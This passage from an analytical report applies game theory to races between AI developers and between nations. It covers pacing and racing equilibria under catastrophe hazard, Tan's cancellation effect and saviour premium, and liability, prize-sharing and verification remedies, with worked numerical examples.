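One example in the paper has α = 2, β = 1, *g* = ½ and *r* = 3. The unit of time is arbitrary, and this report uses ten years. A firm at full speed adds 20% a year to its own profit and takes 10% a year from its rival's, and the discount rate is 30% a year. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both follow the threshold at half speed, which the paper calls pacing, their profits grow by 5% a year. All figures for this example are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

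A profit stream that grows at rate *x* and is discounted at rate *r* is worth 1/(*r* − *x*) years of current profit. A constant hazard λ works like extra discounting and reduces this to 1/(*r* − *x* + λ). Pacing together is safe, so it is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4 years of current profit. Racing together under a 9% hazard is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09), or about 3.45 years.

When the hazard grows during the race, one number can still summarize it. Let *R* be the value of racing together forever, starting level at the threshold. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give the same value:

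$$\lambda^{\text{eff}}=\frac1R-(r-\alpha+\beta).$$

Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 6.4 percentage points for each year of full-speed development that the frontier is ahead of safety. After five years of racing, the frontier is 2.5 years ahead and the hazard is 16%. The effective hazard of the whole race is 9%.

### Three ranges of hazard

The paper compares a racing profile, in which both firms always go at full speed, with a pacing profile. Under the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, the leader plays its best response, and firms that are level both follow the threshold. The effective hazard determines which profile is an equilibrium.

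| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing; joint pacing cannot last |
| Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α | 5% to 10% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 10% | Pacing; the racing profile fails |

The lower boundary is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down together. In the example this is 10% − 5% = 5%, so racing together is worth more than pacing together whenever the hazard is below 5%. Below that level, no threat by a rival can keep a firm at the slower pace, because a firm that races forever gets at least the value of a joint race whatever its rival does. The worst the rival can do to its profits is race too, and that doesn't push the frontier any higher.

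The upper boundary is the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing down alone. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead, exactly at the threshold, and its rival will race no matter what. If the leader drops to half speed, the frontier stays safe as long as the leader remains ahead. But the leader's profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)α, which is 10 points, and the rival's progress reduces its profits either way. If both firms slow down, each gives up only 5 points because the other's progress does less damage to its profits. The two boundaries differ by (1 − *g*)β, so without business stealing there would be no range with two equilibria.

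In that range the firms are in a stag hunt. The paper gives an example with an effective hazard of 9% and a leader with a small lead, equal to one year of full-speed development. If the rival always races, the leader gets 3.45 years of its current profit by racing at once and 3.40 by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing, so it races. If the rival would start to pace after catching up, the leader would get 3.70 by pacing until then, so it would wait.

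In the reckless equilibrium, the firms race jointly under a constant hazard of 9% a year. The chance of disaster is 59% within ten years, and disaster is certain eventually. Each firm's value is still only 14% lower than under joint pacing, because a firm that discounts at 30% a year puts little weight on distant profits.

Racing is not an equilibrium above the upper boundary, but this result depends on what a firm would do if it had a lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* uses Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's plan depends only on the current capabilities and the threshold and must be a best reply in every possible situation, including those where one firm leads. When two firms are level, neither can lower the frontier by slowing down alone. So if a plan only has to be a best reply on the path the firms actually follow, both firms racing from a level start is an equilibrium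 at any hazard, much as in Polborn's model, where the least careful player determines the danger.

### How severity enters

On the scale used earlier, a severity of zero means losing all future profits and nothing more. According to the paper, if firms also counted some of society's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain, and there would be fewer cases in which both firms always race.

The effect is easy to work out for a constant hazard. Suppose that a disaster also costs each firm *C* times the value that pacing would have for it at its current profit, so that pacing is worth 1 and catastrophe −*C*. The lower boundary becomes

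$$\frac{(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)}{1+C}.$$

Doubling 1 + *C* halves the hazard the firms will tolerate, so the hazard and the severity matter through their product, λ(1 + *C*). The upper boundary also falls, to 10%/(1 + 1.2*C*) in the example.

| Severity *C* | Pacing is an equilibrium from | Racing profile fails above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% a year | 10% a year |
| 1 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 9 | 0.5% | 0.85% |
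| 99 | 0.05% | 0.08% |

Reading the table with the hazard fixed also gives the two thresholds from the one-shot game. At a hazard of 1% a year, firms that count only their profits will race. Pacing becomes possible at *C* = 4, the cooperation threshold, and the racing profile disappears above *C* = 7.5, the unilateral threshold.

### Large leads and late starts

In this model a big lead can make the leader less careful, whereas in several earlier models it made the leader more careful, because it would win anyway. The leader's reward for waiting is that the follower will pace once it has caught up, which takes a long time when the lead is large. Under a constant hazard of 9%, a leader on the threshold waits if it is less than about 2.9 years of full-speed development ahead and races forever if its lead is larger. The leader paces regardless of its lead only when the hazard is above 10%.

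The follower also has a reason to hurry. Its racing adds no risk as long as the leader stays on the threshold, and a slower follower would make the leader less willing to wait. A pacing agreement can therefore include a follower that develops at full speed.

Firms that start too far above the safety threshold won't slow down, even if they trust each other, because during a joint pause their profits stop growing and the danger continues. Two evenly matched firms facing a constant hazard of 9% would rather race than pause together if the frontier were more than about seven and a half months of full-speed development above the threshold. A pause from that distance would last 15 months.

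### Faster safety research, patience and accumulating risk

When safety advances faster, pacing firms can go faster too, so racing adds less to their growth. In the example, if safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the boundaries would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. Faster safety progress also makes a race less dangerous, because the racing firms don't get as far ahead of the safety threshold, and this pushes the boundaries up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that the first effect is at least as strong, as long as the hazard doesn't grow faster and faster with distance from the threshold.

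Even very fast safety progress doesn't remove the reckless equilibrium if the hazard builds up gradually. With *g* = ½, the safe and reckless equilibria both exist when each year of development ahead of safety adds between 2.9 and 7.5 points to the yearly hazard. As *g* approaches 1, that range falls only to between 2 and 4 points.

The discount rate affects the two boundaries only if the hazard rises during the race, because patient firms then give more weight to the dangerous later years. In the example with 6.4 points a year, lowering the discount rate from 30% to 20% raises the effective hazard from 9% to 11.2%, which is enough to make the racing profile fail.

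This may help explain why, in Root's RAND paper, repeating the game makes matters worse, but accumulating risks such as misuse, misaligned systems and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. A player in a repeated game may care about the future because it hopes to get ahead or because it fears what the race will become, and accumulating risk strengthens the fear. Root presents this as a possibility, so the paper supports the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size.

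### The threat to race, and models nobody can see

In the pacing profile, firms look only at the current state of the race, but they could also punish past behavior. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers the grim trigger described earlier, in which firms race forever once one of them leaves the pace. The threat is credible if racing is the best reply to a rival that races, which is guaranteed when the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α.

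Under that ceiling, the threat sustains permanent pacing if and only if, at every capability level the firms will reach, each firm values pacing together from then on at least as much as racing together. For the profits in the example, this condition gives the lower boundary again, 5% a year. It also applies when the firms' profits follow other formulas and differ from each other. Whether permanent pacing can last then depends on the firm that gains least from it, and on the capability level at which pacing is least attractive. If both firms know that racing will become more attractive than pacing at some later level, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium even today.

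Firms that use threats can also agree on something riskier than pacing. The paper shows that if the discount rate and the hazard total less than α, two firms can do better by taking turns, one developing while the other waits, even though this exposes them to disaster. For example, if α is 20% a year, a discount rate of 12% and a hazard of 7% meet this condition. The cooperative arrangement that maximizes the firms' profits is therefore not always safe.

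All of this assumes that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. But AI companies use models internally before they release them. In another version of the model, a system earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible only after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret while its rival paces. With a one-year delay, the cheating firm would gain a lead worth half a year of full-speed development. The rival could then start racing but would never catch up, and the cheating firm's profits would stay about 5% higher than if both firms had started the race level.

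A longer delay makes cheating more attractive. The longest delay at which the two firms in the example can still sustain pacing under a constant hazard is as follows.

| Hazard a year | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 5% | none |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | any delay |

Secrecy matters most when the hazard is just high enough to make pacing possible. When the hazard is above 10%, a firm would stay with the threshold even if its rival never reacted to cheating, so the delay makes no difference. Both firms racing is an equilibrium however long the delay is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, such as by admitting outside evaluators like METR, which tests AI systems. In the example, a firm would lose nothing by admitting evaluators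 if its rival did too, because it would give up only the option of cheating on an arrangement it prefers to a race.

The harm from secrecy depends on whether a firm that stops can start again. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which stopping is irreversible and removes all further risk, as if disaster struck only when the technology crossed some unknown line. If the firms observe each other perfectly and know each other to be rational, they never both race forever in equilibrium. When one firm stops, its rival can see that it has stopped for good and then has reason to stop too. If the firms get only very noisy information about each other, each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, and racing until disaster is an equilibrium again.

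Trust has a similar effect in that model. Fudenberg and Koh measure it by how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In the model with reversible pauses, by contrast, racing together can be an equilibrium even between firms that see everything, since a paused firm can always resume. This is an argument for pauses that are hard to undo, such as dismantling equipment, though a firm that stops for good gives up the chance to continue once safety has caught up.

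### How many months a race saves

Gan's calibrated model expresses the choice of speed in months. The race starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering. Its three laboratories split their computing power, which doubles every six months, between capability research, safety research and customers. Each laboratory fixes its research share for the whole period, so it cannot react to its rivals during the race, unlike the two firms above.

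Both using a system of a given capability and training a more capable one create danger. Delay helps in this model only because safety knowledge accumulates with time and reduces both dangers. If safety research produced no knowledge, a slower race would only prolong exposure to danger, and the laboratories would not slow down, whether racing or following a common rule.

A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three would otherwise keep. In the baseline, the winner ends up with four times as much as a loser, which corresponds to *W* = 0.75 and *C* = 0, or a stakes ratio of 0.75. Severity is again fixed at the loss of the business.

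Gan describes each laboratory's choice by the reduction in cumulative hazard it requires before accepting another month of delay. A shared rule requires a reduction of only 0.25%, to offset a month's discounting. A racing laboratory requires 8.3% because it counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which triples the 0.25%, and the contest for the prize adds another 7.5%. The next table shows what happens when one or both of these forces are absent, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

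| | Required reduction per month | Computing power for research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe | Severity *C* with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 0 |
| Each counts all the hazard it creates | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% | 1 |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% | 5 |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 16 |

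The last column and the 37 months are this report's own calculations. They add a further loss to Gan's model, so that a catastrophe is worth −*C* when the discounted value of a win is 1, and find the severity *C* at which racing laboratories would gain nothing by changing their speed slightly. The laboratories slow down gradually as *C* rises, with no threshold at which they switch from racing to pausing. At *C* = 1 the race takes twice as long as at *C* = 0, and at *C* = 16 competing laboratories go as slowly as laboratories with *C* = 0 would under a common rule.

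The column has the weakness noted earlier, that Gan fits the strength of the contest to an assumed pace. If real laboratories already fear more than losing their business, the contest must be stronger than he estimates, and a higher severity would be needed to slow them down.

The contest's share of the gap in risk depends on whether the contest is removed first. The share is over 90% if it is, but 39% if the laboratories already count all the hazard they create. At a 25% chance of catastrophe, the shares are 69% and 20%. The contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects, because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the harm gives every benefit from speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the harm. Removing either one leaves little research.

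The 69-month figure is harder to take literally. Revenue from customers doesn't count in the laboratories' payoffs, so waiting lowers those payoffs by little more than discounting does. Because computing power keeps doubling, cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end only from 18 to 22.1 months, and reaching 69 months requires nearly halting research. If the rule could delay the end by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

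Gan also tests less demanding measures. If only one laboratory adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as when the rule binds all three. Requiring every laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% makes the race safer, but the laboratories respond by raising their research share to the maximum of 75%. The risk falls only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six American companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed.

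In the model, if laboratories published all capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. No laboratory could get ahead, and each would have to account for the full danger of advancing the frontier they share. This is the opposite extreme from the hidden internal models discussed above. The slowdown is weaker to the extent that laboratories publish late or keep some research private, or that foreign rivals read the findings without publishing their own.

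For rival countries, the companion calculations in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) give the chance of global catastrophe after a shared pause and after a lone one. In the same 18-month race, the chance is 6.7% if both sides pause for 24 months and 2.3% if they pause for 36. A leader that pauses alone can do so for 12 months before the follower overtakes it, and the chance is then 29%. If the race would take 36 months at full speed, the three chances are 26%, 10% and 49%, in the same order. The two countries hold back only as long as each could still respond in time to a secret advance by the other.

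## When the size of the loss drops out of the decision

In most of the models above, players become careful once the catastrophe is severe enough. But in a model released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, Tan argues that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy if one player takes the whole prize and both suffer the catastrophe. He makes the same case to policymakers in an essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian policy research organisation.

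### The term that cancels

Tan treats deployment as a real option, meaning a right to invest now or later. Two players each hold the option to deploy AGI. The game ends when one of them deploys, which makes that player the leader and the other the follower.

A safe AGI is worth *V*. The leader pays a cost *I* and the follower gets a share *S* of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The probability that the system is safe is π, and an unsafe system costs each player *D*. Safety improves with the time τ that the players have spent on research:

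$$\pi(\tau)=1-e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

Here λ is the rate at which the players learn to make the system safe, whereas in the previous section it was a hazard. At λ = 0.1 a year, the chance of a safe system is 39% after five years and 63% after ten. The numerical examples in this section are my own calculations from Tan's formulas.

The leader's and follower's payoffs are

$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I$$

$$F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

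Both contain the expected loss (1 − π)*D*, because an unsafe system harms the follower as much as the leader. Subtracting one payoff from the other removes it:

$$L-F=(1-2S)\pi V-I$$

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Leading is better than following once the prize exceeds the preemption threshold,

$$V_P=\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi},$$

which doesn't contain *D*.

A player also has to ask whether deploying is worth anything at all. The leader's payoff is positive only if the prize exceeds the survival threshold,

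$$V_S=\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi},$$

which rises with *D*. Tan calls the range of prizes between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A player there expects to lose by deploying, but expects to lose more if its rival deploys first.

With five years of research at λ = 0.1, *S* = 0 and *I* = 0.1, the preemption threshold is 0.25 whatever the severity, while the survival threshold rises from 1.8 at *D* = 1 to 14.1 at *D* = 9. With a prize of 1 and *D* = 1, the leader expects −0.31 and the follower −0.61, so each player would rather lead. Raising *D* to 9 lowers these payoffs to −5.17 and −5.46, but the difference between them is the same, apart from rounding.

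A worse catastrophe therefore widens the region, which is Tan's most striking result. His published condition for being inside the region needs a small correction: it multiplies the prize by 1 − 2*S*, but the survival threshold requires 1 − *S*. The two factors are equal when the winner takes everything (*S* = 0).

Tan uses the region to explain why the United States and China are speeding up, although real options theory usually favours delay when a technology is very uncertain. He places the present race inside the region, but this is a judgement, since he also says that nobody can observe *D* or π.

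### Tan's contrast with nuclear deterrence

Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff in which each side can strike back. Now π is the chance that a first strike destroys the other side's weapons, and a side that waits survives, so its payoff is about 0. The threshold for striking first is then

$$V_{\text{nuclear}}=\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

It rises with the damage *D* and grows without limit as a first strike becomes less likely to succeed. Tan writes in an essay for the Lowy Institute that mutually assured destruction is "merely a baseline condition" in the AGI race. Waiting does not protect a player from a rival's unsafe system, and a player that has lost the race has no second strike to threaten the winner with.

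The nuclear threshold is the survival threshold with *S* = 0, so the two cases in Tan's algebra differ in the payoff from waiting. That payoff is 0 in the nuclear case, where Tan assumes that the other side also holds its fire, and −(1 − π)*D* in the other, where he assumes that the rival deploys. If a nuclear power were certain that its enemy was about to launch, with the same chance of ruin for both, the damage would cancel in the nuclear case too. So the contrast depends on whether a player that holds back should expect its rival to do the same. Tan has serious reasons for doubting that the rival will, since the winner's advantage may be overwhelming and the loser may have no way to retaliate. But these reasons support a belief about the rival, which is an assumption in the algebra.

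### What a player's own choice changes

Severity affects a decision only after it is multiplied by the change in the probability of catastrophe that the decision makes. Suppose that the winner takes everything, and let *h* be the probability of catastrophe if a player holds back. Deploying is better than holding back when

$$\pi V-I>D\,[(1-\pi)-h],$$

provided the player gets none of the prize after holding back. The square bracket is the danger that the player adds by deploying. Tan compares leading now with following now, so the rival deploys at the same moment and just as safely, and *h* equals 1 − π. The bracket is then zero, and no value of *D* can make a difference. Multiplying any loss by zero would have the same effect.

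*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) discusses a 1996 option game by Grenadier, in which two property owners decide when to redevelop. Grenadier concludes that an owner should wait whenever the follower's current payoff is higher than the leader's, which the 2015 paper calls an "insufficient argument". Tan compares the same two payoffs and infers deployment when the leader's is higher. This inference has a similar gap, because the value of waiting depends on what happens after the wait.

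One possibility is that the rival doesn't deploy. If it deploys with probability *y* when the player holds back, and otherwise nobody builds the system and each player gets 0, then *h* = *y*(1 − π), and the prize at which deploying becomes worthwhile is

$$V=\frac{I+(1-y)(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

At *y* = 1 this is Tan's preemption threshold, and at *y* = 0 it is his survival threshold. These are the edges of the suicide region, and each applies when a player is certain what the rival will do. Between them, the right choice depends on how likely the rival is to deploy.

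With *V* = 1 and *I* = 0, *D* is the severity *C* of earlier sections and *W* is 1. After five years of research, a player at *D* = 1 should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 65% chance that its rival will too. At *D* = 9 it needs only 7%, and at *D* = 99 less than 1%. These thresholds come from applying the formula for the required belief, from the 2026 essay on the trust dilemma, to Tan's payoffs. If the players choose once between deploying and never deploying, the suicide region is a stag hunt. Both deploying is an equilibrium there however large *D* is. Both holding back is also an equilibrium, because the leader's payoff is negative by definition and a standstill is worth 0.

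A standstill is harder to sustain when the players can deploy at any time. Safety keeps improving in Tan's model, so deployment eventually becomes worth more than 0, and each player then wants to deploy just before the other. Knowing this, each wants to deploy a little earlier still. If the rival can deploy an instant after it sees an opening, this process continues back to the preemption threshold, and Tan's conclusion holds.

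### If the rival needs time to respond

Real competitors can't deploy instantly. Suppose that a player that waits can be beaten no sooner than a time Δ from now (a length of time here, not a capability gap). To make waiting look as bad as possible, suppose also that the rival then deploys for certain and takes the whole prize. The waiting player gets nothing, but the system that its rival deploys has had Δ more research. Waiting is better than preempting when

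$$D\,[\pi(\tau+\Delta)-\pi(\tau)]>\pi(\tau)V-I.$$

The left side is the severity times the safety gained during the wait. The right side is the expected prize the player gives up, minus the cost it saves.

With λ = 0.1 a year, τ = 5 years, Δ = half a year, *V* = 1 and *I* = 0, the chance of a safe system is 39.3% now and 42.3% half a year later. The expected prize from winning now is 0.393, and dividing it by the gain in safety of 0.0296 gives a severity of 13.3. Above that severity, a player would rather wait half a year and certainly lose the race than win it now. If the player still had an even chance of winning after the wait, they would prefer to wait above a severity of about 6.2.

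With the same numbers and *V* = 1, the suicide region in Tan's version begins at *D* = 0.65 and never ends. With a half-year response time, it still begins there but ends at 13.3, so high enough severity does deter. That is a high severity, though. A player with *D* = 13.3 and *W* = 1 has a stakes ratio of 0.07, so it would rather lose to its rival than accept an 8% chance of catastrophe.

The required severity is almost inversely proportional to the speed of learning. If safety is again 39% today but improves at 0.2 a year, the required severity is 6.8. At 0.02 a year, it is 65. These figures illustrate how the quantities are related and shouldn't be read as estimates, because nobody has measured λ and Tan's curve assumes that time alone produces safety.

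Now suppose the players take turns, with time Δ between turns. Early in the race, both wait because π is small, so there is little prize to give up, and research improves safety quickly. Later the balance reverses. Backward induction from the date when deployment is plainly worthwhile shows that the first player to move after this switch deploys. The table gives the date of the switch, in years from the start of research, and the chance of catastrophe from a system deployed then, with λ = 0.1, *V* = 1 and *I* = 0. The last column gives the date at which deploying first stops being a losing bet.

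| Severity *D* | Response time of one month | Six months | Two years | Deployment breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 years (99%) | 0.5 (95%) | 1.7 (85%) | 6.9 (50%) |
| 9 | 0.7 (93%) | 3.6 (69%) | 9.7 (38%) | 23 (10%) |
| 99 | 6.0 (55%) | 17.6 (17%) | 29.4 (5%) | 46 (1%) |

The cancellation effect is strongest when there is no response time. The switch then happens at the start, when the system is almost certain to be unsafe, and the severity of the catastrophe makes no difference. With any positive response time, a worse catastrophe delays deployment. The effect of severity is large when rivals respond slowly and small when they respond quickly, so a player whose rival is one month behind has only slightly more reason for caution than Tan's analysis implies.

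Waiting is safer when a rival needs longer to finish its system (the response time) and riskier when a rival's progress stays hidden for longer (the delay in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*).

Tan considers one end of this range, where monitoring confirms that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. He says the leader can then ignore the threat of preemption and wait until deployment has a positive expected value. He also warns that good monitoring could trigger a "breakout", in which a laggard that sees its rival close to deployment might rush out an unsafe system first. In the turn-taking game, the laggard's decision follows the same inequality. If its rival is one month from finishing, the laggard has very little reason to wait, whether it learns this from an inspector or a spy.

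### Which of Tan's results survive

Tan's claim that severity is irrelevant holds only when the player is certain that its rival will deploy at once and just as safely. When *D* is large, small departures from these conditions can matter a lot. At *D* = 9, a 7% doubt about whether the rival would ever deploy was enough to matter.

Tan's finding that players may deploy at an expected loss is much more robust. In every row of the table, the players deploy years before the break-even date. The region still widens with severity. With a half-year response time, each extra unit of *D* raises the upper edge by 1.54, as in Tan, and the lower edge by 0.08, compared with 0 in Tan.

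In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms also race at an expected loss, but a firm's own spending on safety changes the danger. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* adds that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should respond by slowing down. Such a commitment reduces *h* in the earlier formula, so a more severe catastrophe gives a firm more reason to make it. The article also offers the result as an explanation for why company leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it, since common rules would relieve each firm of the pressure to keep pace.

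In Fudenberg and Koh's model of irreversible stopping, one firm's visible stop likewise encourages the other to stop. When monitoring is precise but imperfect, both firms still stop in finite time in every equilibrium, but each is now tempted to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

Older research on the timing of investment found other reasons to wait, but they only partly apply here. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) cites Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1995), who found that adopting a technology later can be an advantage if its quality improves in the meantime, and Hoppe (2000), who showed that uncertainty can turn a rush to be first into a waiting game. The second player learns from the first one's experience, and this is worth more when the technology is less likely to pay off. A shared catastrophe removes most of the advantage of learning this way, because a follower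 learns nothing useful from a disaster that destroys it too. A follower can still learn from failures that hurt mainly the leader, such as a product that doesn't work or a system that its developer has to withdraw.

Tan's scepticism about warning shots, smaller disasters that alert everyone to the danger, also needs qualifying. He argues that a warning shot would raise players' estimates of *D* but change nothing, because *D* cancels. But an accident is also evidence about π, which doesn't cancel. If a player's estimate of π falls from 39% to 20%, with *I* = 0.1 and *S* = 0, Tan's own preemption threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5. This deters the player only if the prize is between those values, so it would do little to slow a race for a very large prize. An accident could do more by making each player expect its rival to stop too, because *y* would then fall while *D* was high.

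### The saviour premium

Severity can also push players to race harder. Suppose that a player believes its own system would be safe with probability π<sub>self</sub> and its rival's with a lower probability π<sub>rival</sub>. In a winner-takes-all race, the difference between leading and following becomes

$$L-F=\pi_{\text{self}}V-I+D(\pi_{\text{self}}-\pi_{\text{rival}}).$$

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. Deploying first now lowers the probability of catastrophe, because it replaces a more dangerous system with a safer one. The preemption threshold falls to

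$$V_{\text{saviour}}=\frac{I-D(\pi_{\text{self}}-\pi_{\text{rival}})}{\pi_{\text{self}}}.$$

The players that fear the catastrophe most, and trust their rival's safety work least, therefore have the strongest motive to race.

If the player learns at 0.1 a year and thinks its rival learns at 0.08, then after five years it puts its own chance of a safe system at 39% and its rival's at 33%. At *D* = 9 the premium is 0.57, more than the 0.39 it expects from the prize. Unless *I* is above 0.57, the threshold is negative, and the player would deploy even if a safe AGI were worth nothing to it, purely to prevent its rival from deploying first.

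The premium depends on the same assumption about the rival. The danger that the player adds by deploying is (1 − π<sub>self</sub>) − *y*(1 − π<sub>rival</sub>). In the example this is 0.607 − 0.670*y*, which is negative only if the player puts the probability *y* that its rival would deploy above about 90%. Below that, deploying first adds more danger than it removes, even if the player is right about being the safer developer, and a more severe loss again counts against deployment.

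The premium can also disappear if the rival is slow to respond. The rival in the example would reach 39% safety after 6.25 years, so if it needs more than 15 months to respond, waiting would lead to a safer system than the player can deploy today. With a six-month response time, the rival's system would be 36% safe, and the premium at *D* = 9 would still be 0.34. The argument for racing to keep the technology from a careless rival is therefore strongest when that rival is close behind, and it does not apply when the rival is years behind.

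Two rivals can also each believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right. If both learn at 0.1 a year and each thinks the other learns at 0.08, each counts the full premium as a reason to race, but neither makes the world safer by going first. The premium is justified only as far as π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub> is a fair estimate, and developers have an incentive to rate their own safety work highly. Independent tests that both sides accept could shrink the premium without changing how bad either side thinks the catastrophe would be.

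### Private liability and prize-sharing

Tan's remedies all aim to alter the difference between leading and following. One is a private liability that falls on the leader alone. If the leader of an unsafe deployment loses an additional *D*<sub>private</sub>, this term appears in only one of the two payoffs and doesn't cancel:

$$V_{P,\text{liability}}=\frac{I+(1-\pi)D_{\text{private}}}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

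Tan's benchmark is a planner who counts both players' losses and would deploy only when the prize exceeds (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)/π. In a winner-takes-all race, the two thresholds match when

$$D_{\text{private}}=2D.$$

He calls this the double liability rule. Tan acknowledges that no company or government could post collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so he recommends the rule mainly for severe but survivable accidents. He adds that a smaller liability still raises the threshold. After five years of research, each unit of liability raises it by 1.54.

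A court destroyed in a catastrophe can't collect a penalty afterward, so Tan wants the leader to post collateral in advance, through escrow accounts or catastrophe bonds. The leader would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not the system turned out to be unsafe. But Tan's formula assumes that the leader pays only if the system fails, which has probability 1 − π. If the forfeit is certain, the collateral that matches the planner's threshold is 2(1 − π)*D*, or 1.2*D* in the example. That is still impossibly large for a global catastrophe, but it is 40% less than the formula requires, and the gap grows as systems become safer.

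The other remedy is to share the prize. A windfall clause, of the kind discussed earlier, raises the follower's share *S*, which makes losing less costly. Tan's critical share is

$$S^*=\frac{(1-\pi)D}{I+2(1-\pi)D}.$$

With *I* = 0.1, this is 46% at *D* = 1 and 49.5% at *D* = 9. It approaches one half as the catastrophe gets worse, because severity does not help in his model and sharing has to remove almost all the advantage of winning.

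A response time makes the remedy much cheaper. When the follower receives a share *S*, waiting is better than preempting if

$$D\,[\pi(\tau+\Delta)-\pi(\tau)]>\pi(\tau)V-I-S\,[\pi(\tau)+\pi(\tau+\Delta)]V.$$

With *V* = 1, *I* = 0, *D* = 9 and a rival that needs half a year, a player prefers to wait once the loser's share reaches 16%. With no response time, the share would have to reach 50%. Tan recommends combining verification with prize-sharing to prevent a last-minute breakout, and this calculation gives another reason to combine them. If inspections assure each player that its rival is at least six months from deployment, the severity of the catastrophe gives both players more reason to wait, so they need to share less of the prize.

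## How bad a rival's victory is compared with catastrophe

Sharing the prize makes a race safer by making defeat less harmful. The harm from defeat matters as much as the harm from the catastrophe, because the stakes ratio *e* = *W*/(1 + *C*) depends on both.

### Two ways to halve the stakes ratio

In the running example, *W* = 1 and *C* = 1 give a stakes ratio of 0.5, and both players race. Halving *W* to 0.5 lowers the ratio to 0.25. Doubling 1 + *C* from 2 to 4, which means raising *C* from 1 to 3, does exactly the same. Either change turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in which a player should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 24% likely to pause. (Figures in this section without a named source are own calculations.)

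Halving *W* has the same effect as raising *C* from 9 to 19, or from 99 to 199, so the equivalent increase in *C* is larger when the catastrophe is already severe. The table shows how the two thresholds in the running example change with *W*.

| Winner's advantage *W* | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | *C* = 3.44 | *C* = 10.3 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 4.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 1.83 |
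| 0.25 | none needed | 0.42 |

If *W* is below 0.45, a cautious equilibrium exists even when catastrophe is no worse than getting nothing. If *W* is below 0.176, it is the only equilibrium.

The equivalence fails if a pause can leave both players without the technology. Suppose this standstill is worth 0.5 on the original scale, and a player that breaks out of it wins three times in four, while its rival resumes carefully and wins the rest. At *W* = 1 and *C* = 1, breaking out is worth 0.525, slightly more than the standstill. Raising *C* to 3 lowers that value to 0.30, so the player holds back. Halving *W* while keeping *C* at 1 raises it to 0.65, because losing to the rival is now less bad. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes a similar point about its own model, which treats defeat as being as bad as catastrophe. Making defeat less bad in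 that model could increase the temptation to race, particularly when the danger is small.

### When defeat is worse than catastrophe

A player with *e* above 1 would rather have a catastrophe than a rival's safe victory. The Cold War slogan "better dead than red", taken literally, expresses this preference. A government can be willing to risk catastrophe without preferring it to defeat. With an *e* of only 0.2, it would accept a 20% chance of catastrophe to escape certain defeat.

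Stafford and colleagues exclude from their model the case where a rival's victory is worse than catastrophe, because the leaders of two rival states might each prefer the other state's hegemony to nuclear annihilation. *International Security Applications* likewise expects states to prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs.

A player with *e* above 1 pauses only if racing is very dangerous. At *e* = 1, if a lone racer wins three times in four, a joint pause is an equilibrium only when a racing winner has at least a 33% risk of causing catastrophe, as calculated earlier. Pausing against a racing rival requires a risk of at least 2*p* − 1, or 50%. At the running example's 15% risk, a player with *e* above 1 races whatever its rival does.

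A worse catastrophe can still change this. A player with *W* = 2 has *e* above 1 only while *C* is below 1, and the table gives its thresholds as 3.44 and 10.3. But if a player considers a rival's victory worse than any catastrophe, its *W* grows with *C*. Its stakes ratio then never falls to 1, and no catastrophe is severe enough to deter it at a 15% risk.

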